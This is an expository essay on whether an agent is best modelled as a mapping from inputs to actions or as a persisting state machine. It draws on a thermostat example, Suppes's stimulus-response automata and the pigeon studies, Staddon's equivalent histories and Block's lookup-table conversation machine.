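# Modelling an agent as a persisting system with internal state or as a mapping from inputs to actions

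## The kinds of model and when they are interchangeable

In the broad sense shared by psychology, economics, philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in inputs and produces actions. A pigeon in a laboratory, a player in a repeated game and a thermostat are all agents in this sense. A model of an agent is a description that lets us work out what the agent will do, or how likely it is to do it. The model may be a rule that leads from inputs to actions, a table of probabilities for what happens next, or a description of a system that lasts through time and carries an internal state. Internal state is whatever the agent keeps from one moment to the next that affects its later actions.

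These descriptions come from different fields and are often compatible, though their users sometimes treat them as rival accounts of what an agent is. In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem about machines that read strings of symbols, and the same reasoning shows when a rule over past inputs is equivalent to a machine with internal states. Where the descriptions differ, we can compare how well they predict and explain action, and how much memory, data and computation they need. One small device illustrates most of the differences.

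### A thermostat described four ways

A thermostat might switch a heater on when the temperature falls below 19 degrees Celsius, switch it off when the temperature rises above 21, and leave it as it was in between. Engineers call this hysteresis. Lee and Seshia, in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, model a thermostat with limits of 18 and 22 degrees around a target of 20, and explain that the gap prevents chattering, which is rapid on-and-off switching near a single limit. For the first thermostat, only three classes of reading matter: cold (below 19), middle (19 to 21) and hot (above 21).

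A policy is any complete rule for action. The simplest kind is a reactive mapping, or memoryless policy, which fixes the action from the latest input alone. It can be written aₜ = f(oₜ), where oₜ is the input at step t and aₜ is the action. For the thermostat, f(cold) = on and f(hot) = off, but f(middle) has no correct value, because at 20 degrees the heater is on if the room is warming up from 17 and off if it is cooling from 23.

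A reactive mapping that returns probabilities still can't reproduce the heater's behaviour. Suppose f(middle) gives "on" half the time. The mapping then predicts that the heater will switch on and off repeatedly at middle readings, which the gap is meant to prevent. If ten middle readings follow a cold one, the real heater stays on throughout, but the mapping gives that outcome a probability of 1 in 1,024.

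A history mapping gives an agent's action, or its probability, as a function of the history, which is the full sequence of inputs and past actions up to the present. In notation, aₜ = F(hₜ). The inputs alone are enough if the agent is deterministic, because they determine its actions, but not if it randomises. For example, suppose a device tosses a coin on its first day and then either heats for ever or stays off for ever, depending on the result. The result can be inferred from its past actions but not from its past inputs. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) starts from this description and defines an agent as a function from histories to probabilities over actions, leaving aside the mechanism that produces them.

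A history mapping describes the thermostat correctly, but it is enormous when written out as a table. With three classes of reading, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences of ten readings, and each needs a row. Each further reading triples the number of rows. For a day of readings taken once a minute, the number of rows would have 688 digits.

A state model replaces the table with two rules. An update rule u changes the internal state after each input, sₜ = u(sₜ₋₁, oₜ), and an action rule π picks the action from the state, aₜ = π(sₜ). If the number of states is finite, the model is a finite automaton. Lee and Seshia define the state of a system as an encoding of everything about its past that affects its reaction to present or future inputs. For the thermostat that is very little, and the whole model fits in six rows:

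| State before | Reading | State after, and action |
|---|---|---|
| on | cold | on |
| on | middle | on |
| on | hot | off |
| off | cold | on |
| off | middle | off |
| off | hot | off |

In some definitions, the action depends on the latest input as well as the state. This makes little difference, because converting such a machine into one whose action depends only on its state multiplies the number of states by at most the number of actions.

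A Markov chain has no inputs at all. It consists of a set of states and a transition matrix, a table whose entry P(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j in one step, so that every row adds up to one. The chain has the Markov property: given its present state, its past adds nothing to the prediction of what comes next. (When nobody can observe the state and one has to infer it from its effects on behaviour, it is a hidden state.) To get a chain for the thermostat one needs a room to put it in. Here is one with invented probabilities, where each state pairs the latest reading with what the heater is now doing:

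| From / to | cold, on | middle, on | hot, off | middle, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold, on | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| middle, on | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| hot, off | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| middle, off | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

This matrix describes the thermostat and the room together. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish how an environment responds to actions, how an agent responds to observations, and the joint process that results when the two interact. A fixed policy in a fully observed environment always produces a Markov chain, but the chain's probabilities depend on both the agent and the environment. Opening a window changes these probabilities but not the six-row table. In a summer when the room never drops below 19 degrees, the heater stays off for months, and the resulting chain is identical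 to the chain for a broken switch. Predicting what the thermostat would do in January requires the state model or the history mapping.

### Turning one description into another

A state model can be converted mechanically into a history mapping. Starting from a fixed state, we apply the update rule to each input in turn and read off the action at the end of the history. If the thermostat starts in "off" and the readings are cold, middle, middle, hot, middle, the states that follow are on, on, on, off, off, so F assigns "off" to this history. The same procedure fills in all 59,049 rows for ten readings. Only the row with ten middle readings depends on the starting state, because any cold or hot reading sets the state regardless of what it was before. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), which deals with decision problems where the agent sees only part of its situation, calls the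 unrolled update rule a "history compression function".

The simplest way to convert a mapping from histories to actions into a state model is to make the entire history the internal state. The update rule then appends the newest entry to a list. Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, treats ordinary history-based policies as this special case. Every agent with a history mapping therefore has some state model, but this one is no more compact than the mapping, because the number of states grows with every step.

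The good solution merges histories that make no difference to the future. For a deterministic agent it has four steps:

1. Count two histories h and h′ as equivalent if the agent would act identically from now on whatever inputs came next. In symbols, F(hw) = F(h′w) for every finite sequence w of further inputs, including the empty sequence.
2. Let each class of equivalent histories be one state. Write [h] for the class that contains h. The starting state is the class of the empty history.
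3. Define the update rule by u([h], o) = [ho]. It does not matter which history one picks from the class: if h and h′ are equivalent, they behave alike under every continuation, and that includes every continuation beginning with o.
4. Define the action rule by π([h]) = F(h). This is safe because the empty continuation was part of the test in step 1.

Working through an input sequence one symbol at a time shows that the new model reproduces F at each step. No model with fewer states can do this. If two histories lead a state model of the agent to the same state, the model will act identically after both, so the histories are equivalent. Every state model of the agent therefore needs at least one state per class.

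Applying this to the thermostat divides the 59,049 sequences into two classes, according to whether the most recent reading outside the middle band was cold or hot. The all-middle history belongs with the hot class if the device started in "off". The behaviour therefore requires exactly two states, whatever the device is made of.

Some behaviours need infinitely many states. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, proves that a deterministic behaviour has a finite-state implementation exactly when it meets three conditions: the agent produces one action per input, later inputs never alter earlier actions, and the input histories fall into finitely many classes, where histories in the same class have the same future behaviour. ("Reactive" here means acting in real time, and such an agent may have a long memory.) The post gives the example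 of an agent that reads a stream of 0s and 1s and outputs 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is a perfect square, a behaviour that fails the third condition. After four 1s, the next square is five more 1s away; after nine, it is seven away; after sixteen, it is nine away. No two of these histories have the same future, so no finite set of states is enough. A short program can follow the rule, but only if its counter can grow without limit.

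For agents that randomise, Baltieri and colleagues put two histories in the same class when both give the same distribution over future actions for every possible sequence of future observations. The idea comes from computational mechanics, a branch of statistical physics that studies how processes store information about their past. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) calls these classes causal states. For a process without inputs, the causal states form the unique smallest model that generates the process and in which the present state and next output determine the next state.

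### What equivalence leaves open

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. The thermostat's history mapping and its six-row table are equivalent, so an experimenter who only feeds in readings and watches the heater cannot find evidence for one over the other. Wilson defines the term more narrowly, also requiring both agents to have the same set of memory states and to end each step in the same state.

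The choice between equivalent descriptions is a matter of taste when predicting responses to readings, but not when explaining them. *Formalising the intentional stance* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) separates a system's outward behaviour, which it represents without any internal state, from a mechanistic description, which posits an internal state to account for that behaviour. For example, suppose a power cut resets the device to "off" while the room is at 20 degrees. A state model matched to the physical switch predicts that the heater will now stay off. The history mapping makes no prediction, because a power cut is not a reading and so appears in none of its rows.

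The classes do not reveal the mechanism either. A thermostat might contain a counter that cycles from one to five with each reading and has no effect on the heater. It would have ten physical configurations but still only two classes of history. Ned Block's imagined machine, which converses by looking up every reply in a vast table, is an extreme case, deliberately designed so that its outward behaviour does not reflect its inner workings. The construction gives the minimum state an agent must carry, and finding out what else the agent contains requires examining its mechanism.

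Equivalence is also hard to establish from outside. McGregor and colleagues assume a theorist who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, over as many trials as needed, but real observers have finite records. An automaton with 101 states, which can count up to 100, will match the perfect-square agent until the 101st 1 arrives.

### Why a bounded agent updates step by step

In theory, the state can be any function of the history, but a physical agent is more limited. Poole and Mackworth (2019), in *Agent architectures and hierarchical control*, observe that an agent has access only to what it has remembered, so its controller must decide at each moment what to do and what to remember. Their example is a program that buys snacks for a house. It keeps one number, a running average of the price, and moves it a twentieth of the way towards each new price. If the current price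 is below nine-tenths of the average and there are fewer than 60 packets in stock, it buys 48. Otherwise, it buys 12 if there are fewer than 12 in stock and none if there are 12 or more. Two houses with different price histories but the same average will order the same amount whenever they have the same current price and stock.

Abel and colleagues formalize this by defining a bounded agent as a finite set of states S, a starting state s₀, an action rule π and an update rule u, where sₜ = u(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The new state depends only on the old state, the last action and the newest observation. "State" covers everything about the agent, including its parameters and its rules for learning, so an agent that revises its own policy still fits the definition. Their update rule is deterministic, which they acknowledge is less expressive than a stochastic one. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian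 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows stochastic updates. Its example is a chatbot that keeps a summary of the user's intent and of what has already been mentioned, and updates it after each message to avoid conditioning on an ever longer conversation.

The requirement to update the state step by step rules out most ways of summarising a history that would be possible if the whole history were available at once. Suppose an agent must report whether the tenth reading back, counting the latest as the first, was cold. It has only two possible reports, but it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Because it cannot recover a reading it has dropped, it has to keep a record of whether each of the last ten readings was cold.

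Speed also limits which agent functions a machine can implement. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, distinguishes an agent function, which maps sequences of inputs to actions, from the program that implements it on a given machine. Every program implements one agent function, but many agent functions have no program that delivers every action on time. A personal computer that searched a chess position to the end would pick an optimal move but lose on time, so the function it implements is not the optimal one.

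The number of states an agent needs can also differ greatly from the number needed to model its environment. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, the environment is a single hidden bit that one action redraws at random and another holds fixed, with a noisy reading after every step. Predicting the readings under every possible sequence of actions takes infinitely many states, because each additional hold can produce new degrees of confidence about the bit. But a controller that redraws the bit, holds it once or twice and then redraws it again uses only three memory states.

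### The Markov property belongs to the description

Suppose someone records only the readings from the thermostat in the earlier transition matrix. In the long run, a middle reading is followed by a cold one 10 per cent of the time, a hot one 10 per cent of the time and another middle one 80 per cent of the time. These averages are correct, but they predict the next reading poorly because they ignore the earlier ones. If the room has just warmed from cold to middle, the heater is on, so the next reading has a 20 per cent chance of being hot and no chance of being cold. Since earlier readings improve the prediction, the readings alone lack the Markov property. If each reading also includes whether the heater is on, earlier readings no longer improve the prediction, even though the thermostat and the room are the same.

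Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, find the same pattern in magnets. We can describe a piece of iron's response to a magnetic field as depending on the fields it was exposed to before or, just as accurately, on the present field and the iron's present magnetisation. They say that investigators who find a memory effect look for more variables to measure until the effect disappears. Conversely, lumping states together, as the reading-only record does, generally destroys the Markov property.

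Whether an agent is Markov therefore depends on what we count as its state and inputs. Any agent is Markov if we take its entire history as the state, so it is more informative to ask how small a state is sufficient and which variables are treated as inputs. For example, if the thermostat is wired to detect whether the heater is running, a reactive mapping from the reading and heater status to an action reproduces its behaviour without error. The mapping has the same six rows as before, but the one bit of memory is now in the heater instead of the thermostat.

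### Three senses of persistence

People who prefer state models often say that these models reflect the fact that agents persist. Persistence can mean that information carries over, that a mechanism continues, or that the later agent is the same agent as the earlier one.

Information carries over when something at one step affects the agent's action at a later step. The thermostat carries over one bit, whereas a thermostat with a single limit at 20 degrees carries over none.

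A mechanism persists when the same device goes on applying the same rules. The cheap thermostat may persist in this sense for twenty years, so a reactive mapping can be an accurate model of a very durable object. Information can also persist when the mechanism does not, as when a fitter replaces the 19-to-21 thermostat overnight and sets the new one to the old one's position.

The formalism takes for granted which later thing is the same agent as an earlier one, because writing sₜ₋₁ and sₜ assumes that both are states of one agent. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) studies artificial worlds where this is not given in advance. One is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed local rule. A small pattern called a glider can travel across the grid, and methods that pick out patterns one moment at a time can usually match the glider at one step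 with the glider at the next. But if two gliders collide and a glider emerges, these methods do not determine which of the two it is, if either. Biehl needs a way to identify an agent over time because otherwise no sequence of perceptions and actions can be assigned to a single agent, and there is no history to use as input to any of the models.

Predicting what a thermostat will do from its history requires choosing whether to follow the device or the room. Suppose two identical thermostats hang in two rooms, both at 20 degrees, with the north room's heater on and the south room's heater off, and someone swaps the thermostats. The north room's history predicts that its heater will stay on, while the history of the thermostat now hanging there predicts that it will go off. The thermostat's history gives the right answer because the thermostat stores the on/off state. If the heaters stored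 that state and the thermostats read it through a wire, the room's history would give the right answer.

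## A pigeon trained to behave as a two-state machine

For much of the twentieth century, many experimental psychologists tried to explain behaviour without appealing to anything inside the animal. John B. Watson launched this programme, behaviourism, in 1913. According to the psychologist John Staddon in *Behaviorism*, Watson wanted psychology to be an objective science that aimed to predict and control behaviour. Stimulus-response theorists explained an animal's behaviour by the connections that training creates between stimuli (inputs) and responses (actions). In 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky published a hostile review of *Verbal Behavior*, B. F. Skinner's behaviourist account of language, and many linguists came to believe that no theory built on conditioning could explain how people learn to speak.

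Patrick Suppes, a philosopher and psychologist at Stanford, complained that the linguists had offered neither theorems nor data to support their sweeping claim. In *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata*, Suppes (1969) proved that for any connected finite automaton, some stimulus-response model becomes isomorphic to it in the limit of training. "Connected" means that each other state can be reached from the starting state by some sequence of inputs. "Isomorphic" means that the states and inputs of the two systems can be paired one to one so that their transition rules agree. Suppes aimed to refute the view that conditioning is inadequate even in principle. He did not claim that children learn language this way, and finite automata can handle only the simplest class of grammars.

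### The maze table

Suppes thought critics had mistaken a narrow range of experiments for the limits of the theory. In classical conditioning, where a dog learns to salivate at a bell, the corresponding automaton has one input and one state. A discrimination experiment, where an animal learns to turn left at a black card and right at a white one, has several inputs, but the correct response still depends only on the latest one, so a reactive mapping is enough.

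The simplest case that goes further is a rat in a maze. At each choice point the rat can turn left or right, and it sees either a black or a white card. The experimenter rewards turns according to this table:

| Last turn | Card | Rewarded turn |
|---|---|---|
| left | black | left |
| left | white | right |
| right | black | right |
| right | white | left |

A black card means "repeat your last turn" and a white card means "switch". If the rat has just turned left and then meets black, white, white and black cards, it should go left, right, left, left. The maze can be any length. If the cards come up at random, a rat that always makes the same turn for a given colour will be correct only half the time.

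Training that connects cards to turns cannot produce this behaviour. Suppose the rat has just turned left and meets two white cards in a row. The experimenter rewards a right turn at the first and a left turn at the second, so the white card's connection keeps switching between "right" and "left".

Suppes solved this by identifying the machine's internal states with the animal's own responses. The two states of the maze machine are "has just turned left" and "has just turned right". The stimulus is then the pair of the last response and the present card. Each of the four possible pairs always calls for the same turn, so the animal can learn each one as an ordinary stimulus-response connection. Together, the four connections are the transition table.

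In the model, each trial presents one pair. If the pair is already connected to a response, the animal makes that response. Otherwise it guesses, and every response has some chance of being the guess. The experimenter then indicates the correct response, and with a fixed probability c the pair becomes connected to it. Other pairs do not change on that trial.

The proof that training succeeds requires only these rules and the assumption that every input has some chance of appearing on every trial. Since the experimenter always indicates the correct response, no pair becomes connected to a wrong one, and the number of correct connections never falls. The automaton is connected, so a short run of suitable inputs and responses leads to any pair that still lacks its correct connection. Whatever has happened before, the probability of such a run followed by successful conditioning is above some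 fixed positive number. Each remaining pair therefore has another chance to be conditioned every few trials, and the probability that it is never conditioned is zero.

The learner in the model has plenty of internal state, so the theorem does not prove that behaviour needs none. Suppes counts 64 states for the two-state, two-card case. Each of the four pairs and the start signal may or may not have its connection, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the last response could be either of two, which doubles the total. The connections are internal state because they last from trial to trial and affect what the animal does later. They determine which automaton the animal has become, and the last response determines which state that automaton is in. The theorem removes the need for a further, unobserved state once training is over.

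Suppes later looked for a physical basis for the connections. In *Phase-Oscillator Computations as Neural Models of Stimulus-Response Conditioning and Response Selection*, Suppes, de Barros and Oas (2010) represented stimuli and responses as groups of neurons that oscillate together, and what the learner had learned as the strength of the coupling between groups. Their simulations matched the data from three behavioural experiments well.

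### What the pigeons could see

Suppes's experimental colleagues disagreed about whether rats would master the maze schedule, but most were confident that pigeons could learn to respond like a two-state automaton. Diebold and Ebbesen then trained two pigeons to do so. The birds readily produced sequences of several hundred responses, with an error rate well under 1 per cent.

However, the experimenters showed each bird its own previous response as an external stimulus. Suppes acknowledges that this greatly reduces the load on the animal's memory. In fact, it removes any need to remember the last response, because the bird can see everything in the first two columns of the table. A pigeon with a reactive mapping from four displays to two responses would perform perfectly. The apparatus stores the one bit that the task requires, as the heater did when the thermostat could detect whether the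 heater was running.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that pigeons can learn four connections and apply them reliably, but it doesn't show that they can keep track of their own last response. While the display works, a bird that remembers its last response will behave the same as one that reads it from the display. Switching the display off, or making it show the wrong response, would distinguish the two birds.

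### Arbib on memory and learning time

The computer scientist Michael Arbib criticised the theorem on this point in 1969. Suppes had also applied it to TOTE hierarchies, plans built from units that test a condition, operate, test again and exit. Arbib objected that an organism following such a plan would have to take in complete information about its progress and everything it was sensing in the world, and that its "input channels would be completely overloaded".

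Suppes (1969), in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies*, replied that Arbib had given no detailed analysis to show that this was a problem. But he agreed that displaying the last response was not a general method and would not work for language or children's arithmetic. He suggested that a response might instead leave a trace in the organism, or that the organism might make intermediate responses internally. Either proposal puts the memory back inside the animal. Arbib answered that he had never believed that memory must return through the input, and had only described the mechanism on which the theorem relied.

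Arbib's other main objection was that learning would take too long. A plan with eight components, each of which can be in four states, has 4⁸ = 65,536 states. With only two inputs, the learner would need 131,072 connections. It can gain at most one per trial, with probability c. If c is 0.1, learning them all takes more than 1.3 million trials on average, compared with at least 40 for the four connections in the maze.

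Suppes thought this was in many ways the most serious issue Arbib had raised, and accepted that there would not be time to condition a very large number of states one by one. But he argued that no one had shown that a real skill needs so many. A person can toss a coin a hundred times without having a separate state for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes. Suppes conjectured that most cognitive tasks need far fewer states than people supposed. His best example was column addition, which needs two.

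### Nelson and the hidden carry

Adding two numbers column by column from the right requires remembering only whether there is a carry. The input is the next pair of digits, the state is 0 or 1, and the output is the digit to write down. Suppes used this automaton to analyse schoolchildren's mistakes, with one probability for writing the wrong digit, another for missing a carry and a third for carrying when there was nothing to carry. His earlier statistical models could relate a problem's difficulty to the number of carries in it. The automaton also gives a probability of error for each digit and a reason for the error.

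The same example shows why responses cannot always stand in for states. In both 47 + 15 and 41 + 11, the child first writes 2 and then sees a column containing 4 and 1. The last response and the present stimulus are the same, but the correct next digit is 6 in the first sum and 5 in the second, so no single connection from that response and stimulus to a digit can be right for both. The problem disappears if the child says "carry one" aloud, because the state is then a response again. Suppes remarks that most teachers require this at the beginning.

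The philosopher R. J. Nelson argued in the 1969 paper "Behaviorism Is False" that the behaviour of some automata cannot be described without mentioning internal states, which seemed to contradict Suppes's theorem. Nelson (1975), in *Behaviorism, finite automata, and stimulus response theory*, resolved the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of machine. An acceptor starts in a fixed state, reads a string of inputs and accepts the string if it finishes in one of certain states. A transducer need not start in any particular state and has a separate rule for its outputs. Suppes's model was adequate for acceptors but not for transducers.

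Nelson also argued that we can explain the behaviour of some automata without being able to predict it. We can state their transition and output rules in full, but we can't predict what they will do unless we know the complete history or have indirect information about the present internal state. Suppose someone who knows all the rules of addition walks in halfway through a child's long addition and sees that the next column contains 4 and 1. This person can't tell whether the next digit will be 5 or 6. Checking the digits in the previous column may not help, because if they add up to nine, that column produces a carry only if it received one. After a long run of such columns, the observer must go back to where the run began, or look at what the child has written.

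Suppes (1975), in *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*, agreed with Nelson about all this, including the charge that he had moved too quickly from internal states to outputs. The paper describes a "neobehaviorism" that still takes only stimuli and responses as its data but allows internal structures that nobody can observe directly, such as hierarchies of memory.

### Learning only from "right" and "wrong"

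Suppes thought Nelson had missed the main limitation of the 1969 theorem, which was the kind of feedback it assumed. If a child gives the wrong answer to 7 + 5, a teacher can say "12" or just "wrong, try again". Suppes calls the first kind determinate. His original model needed determinate feedback after every response, so every response had to be visible to the trainer.

Suppes and his former student William Rottmayer developed a model that does without it. The learner sees a display to classify, such as a line drawing, and makes a series of internal responses before answering "yes" or "no". The trainer says only whether the answer was right. If it was, each unconnected stimulus the learner sampled along the way has a probability c of becoming connected to the response the learner made to it. If the answer was wrong, each connected stimulus the learner sampled has a probability d of losing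 its connection. Suppes states that for any class of displays that a finite automaton can recognise, some model of this kind will, in the limit, classify displays as well as the automaton does.

*Learning Theory for Probabilistic Automata and Register Machines* (Suppes, 1977) explains that determinate feedback can make the learner isomorphic to the automaton, whereas yes-or-no feedback guarantees only behavioural equivalence. For example, suppose a learner must say whether a row of cards contains an even number of white ones. It could use two internal responses, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far", or it could use four, counting the white cards 0, 1, 2, 3 and then starting again at 0, and answer "yes" on 0 or 2. Both learners are always right, so they receive the same feedback from the trainer. But they are not isomorphic, because two states cannot be paired one-to-one with four.

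The first theorem seemed to make internal states acceptable to behaviourists, because if states are responses, anyone who watches the animal can see which state it is in. Under the second theorem, however, a trainer can produce perfect performance without knowing what states the learner uses or how many it has. Suppes regarded equivalence, as opposed to isomorphism, as characteristic of neobehaviorism. He also said that whether one called the unobserved steps "implicit responses" or "internal states" was a matter of terminology, since the axioms would be the same. By this point the theory is a state model with a learning rule. It keeps behaviourism's view of evidence, that we can find out about another creature's mental life only from its behaviour.

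Neither theorem gives much information about how long learning takes. Suppes conceded that a proof of eventual success is of little use if the last error comes far later than it does in real learners. In the 1977 paper he extended the approach to register machines, simple computers that can perform any computation given enough memory. The learner writes a program at random, keeps it while its answers are right and erases it after a mistake. For a concept with three separate cases of up to ten lines each, a learner writing a single 30-line program has to search about 4³⁰, or a billion billion, possibilities. Learning the cases one at a time and then combining them reduces this to about 3.3 million. Suppes suspected that even this was too slow, and concluded that learners must build up skills in a much more extensive hierarchy.

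### Staddon's equivalent histories

Staddon, who studied animal learning throughout his career, argued that psychology cannot be based on stimuli and responses alone. One of his arguments uses two pigeons, each with two keys to peck. Pigeon A gets about 50 food rewards for pecking the left key and then 300 for pecking the right. Pigeon B gets all 350 for pecking the right. By the last day of training, both birds peck only the right key. Then the experimenter stops the food. Pigeon B pecks the right key more and more slowly until it stops, while pigeon A also tries the left key before stopping.

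Just before the food stopped, the two birds were in the same situation and doing the same thing, so neither the present stimulus nor the last response can explain the difference. Suppes's 1969 model cannot explain it either if we treat the keys as a single stimulus. In that model, a stimulus is connected to at most one response at a time, so when the connection to "right" replaces the connection to "left", nothing remains of the earlier training.

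Howard Rachlin, another behaviourist, would deal with such cases by defining behaviour over longer stretches of time. If a bird's behaviour includes its whole past, the two pigeons were never behaving alike, so it is not puzzling that they diverge. This amounts to a history mapping. Staddon objects that it does not compress the data, and so gives no principled way to predict how a bird with a new history will behave.

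His alternative, taken from the theory of finite-state machines, is to define each internal state by a set of equivalent histories, as in the smallest state model of the thermostat. In his hypothetical example, a bird rewarded ten times on the right and then ten times on the left might behave, once the food stops, like a bird rewarded ten times on the left, fifteen on the right and five more on the left. There might even be a formula for equivalence, for example that all histories with equal numbers of rewards on the two keys are equivalent.

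In *Theoretical behaviorism*, Staddon (2021) says that an internal state in this sense defines which responses are available to the animal in a given context. He still calls the state conceptual, as opposed to physiological, and it need not be a thought or a condition of the brain. He accepts that experimenters could never list all the states of a real animal, because there are too many histories to try and each takes time. In practice, they have to guess at a model of how experience changes the state and then test it.

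Staddon's simplest worked case is habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated, harmless stimulus. Tiny worms called *C. elegans* often turn when someone taps their dish. They respond less and less to repeated taps, and the decline is greater when the taps come every 10 seconds than every 60. A single number for the strength of the reflex isn't enough to describe the worm's state because, Staddon says, the response is often weaker after closely spaced stimuli and yet recovers faster.

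A model with two fading memories allows two worms to respond equally to a tap now but differently later. Each tap adds to both a fast-fading and a slow-fading memory, and the response is the strength of the tap minus the total memory. As an invented example, suppose that the fast memory halves every 10 seconds, the slow one halves every 100 seconds, and a tap has strength 1. One worm has 0.5 in fast memory and 0.1 in slow memory, and another has 0.1 in fast and 0.5 in slow. Both would now respond to a tap with strength 0.4. After 50 seconds without taps, the first would respond with strength 0.91 and the second with strength 0.64. Closely spaced taps leave a worm more like the first, because most of what they add is in the fast memory.

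Even for habituation, Staddon needs a state with at least two numbers, and he expects other kinds of learning to need many more. Reddy's *Unifying theories in high-dimensional biophysics* also treats an animal's internal state as a representation of its history and its drives, such as hunger, and lists how many dimensions that state has as an open question.

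## A conversation machine that is only a lookup table

Suppes and Staddon disagreed about how much a theory should assume is going on inside an animal, but both tested their theories against behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour cannot settle whether something is intelligent, even if we include everything it would have done in other circumstances. By "intelligence" he means the possession of thought or reason. Block imagines a machine that converses sensibly for an hour by looking up every reply.

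### Dispositions and capacities

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improves the test for the behaviourist by removing the judge, because judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked to talk in private to his program of about 200 lines, which picks out words such as "father" and returns stock questions. Block also grants, for the sake of argument, that we can define a "sensible" reply without presupposing intelligence. A behaviourist could then define intelligence as the disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

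Block treats a disposition, roughly, as a list of conditionals of the form "if input i occurs, output o follows". The conditionals for a capacity also mention internal states, as in "if the system is in state s and input i occurs, output o follows". A paralysed person and a clever person pretending to be stupid both lack the disposition to answer questions but have the capacity. Since both are intelligent, Block replaces "disposition" with "capacity" in the definition.

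Some behaviourists would object that this already gives internal states too large a role. Block makes the concession anyway, because he wants to show that even the more generous definition fails.

### The machine and its place in the store

The argument has four premises:

1. On the behaviourist definition, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to every sequence of remarks is intelligent.
2. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. A large enough team could in principle list them all and keep those in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout.
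3. A simple machine that stores this list has the capacity. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, and so on.
4. The machine is not intelligent. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

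The capacity to produce sensible replies is therefore not sufficient for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, a view Block calls psychologism. This view allows that Martians whose minds work very differently from ours could be intelligent, because it excludes only certain ways of producing sensible replies.

Block also describes a version that stores a tree. The programmers choose one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could follow, and so on. With ten possible remarks at each of three turns, the tree holds 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies.

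Block's machine has an internal state, even though it calculates nothing and its store never changes. Suppose a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and asks ten minutes later, "What's my name?" A reactive mapping from the latest remark to a reply would fail, because the right answer depends on the earlier remark. Block's machine succeeds because its table is a history mapping, keyed by the whole conversation. To use the table, the machine must keep track of its place in the tree, and that place is an internal state. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, describes the table as a finite-state machine whose states are the judge's remarks so far.

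The state is easier to see in Pelczar's version, from *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. A computer full of numbered spreadsheets controls a human body. At each moment the computer looks up the body's sensory input in the open sheet. The row it finds gives a movement for the body to make and the number of the sheet to open next. The only state the system carries from one moment to the next is which sheet is open.

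Unlike ordinary programs, these machines never merge histories. A programmer would store the judge's name in one variable and use the same branch for Pradeep, Fred and Michio, whereas the table has a separate branch for each.

### How large the table is

Block uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. The tree is smaller because it branches only at the judge's remarks. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

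McDermott allows messages of up to 500 characters, made mostly from the 10,000 most common words, and gets roughly 10³⁶⁷ possible messages per turn. Fifty turns then require (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰ = 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ replies, though McDermott gives the total as 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, each far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

The internal state is small by comparison. Numbering 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ places in a tree takes about 61,000 bits, or less than eight kilobytes. Almost all the bulk is in the rules that link each place and remark to a reply.

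Block answers the objection about size by saying that the machine only has to be logically possible. The behaviourist definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it. This is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour, but it doesn't affect someone who treats the test as evidence of intelligence. McDermott cites the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, who hold that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, machines that do well in the test think. A table of 10⁷⁵⁰ replies could not fit in the universe as we know it, so a real machine that could handle all those conversations would have to work in some other way.

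Block suggests that a smaller table might be enough if it used tricks like Weizenbaum's and only had to converse as well as a bored or distracted person. McDermott objects that nobody has found tricks that shrink the table significantly without solving the hard problems of artificial intelligence, such as how to represent knowledge and follow a topic.

Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence be defined as the capacity to reply sensibly without exponential growth in the resources needed. Block answers that this definition concedes his argument, because it sets a condition on internal processing. It might also exclude people, if human brains only delay this growth for long enough to get by.

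### Ben-Yami, McDermott and Pelczar

Block argues that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. He is answering the possible objection that he gives "intelligent" a new meaning, since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. In his example, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but anyone who learns the method stops treating the games as evidence of Jones's intelligence.

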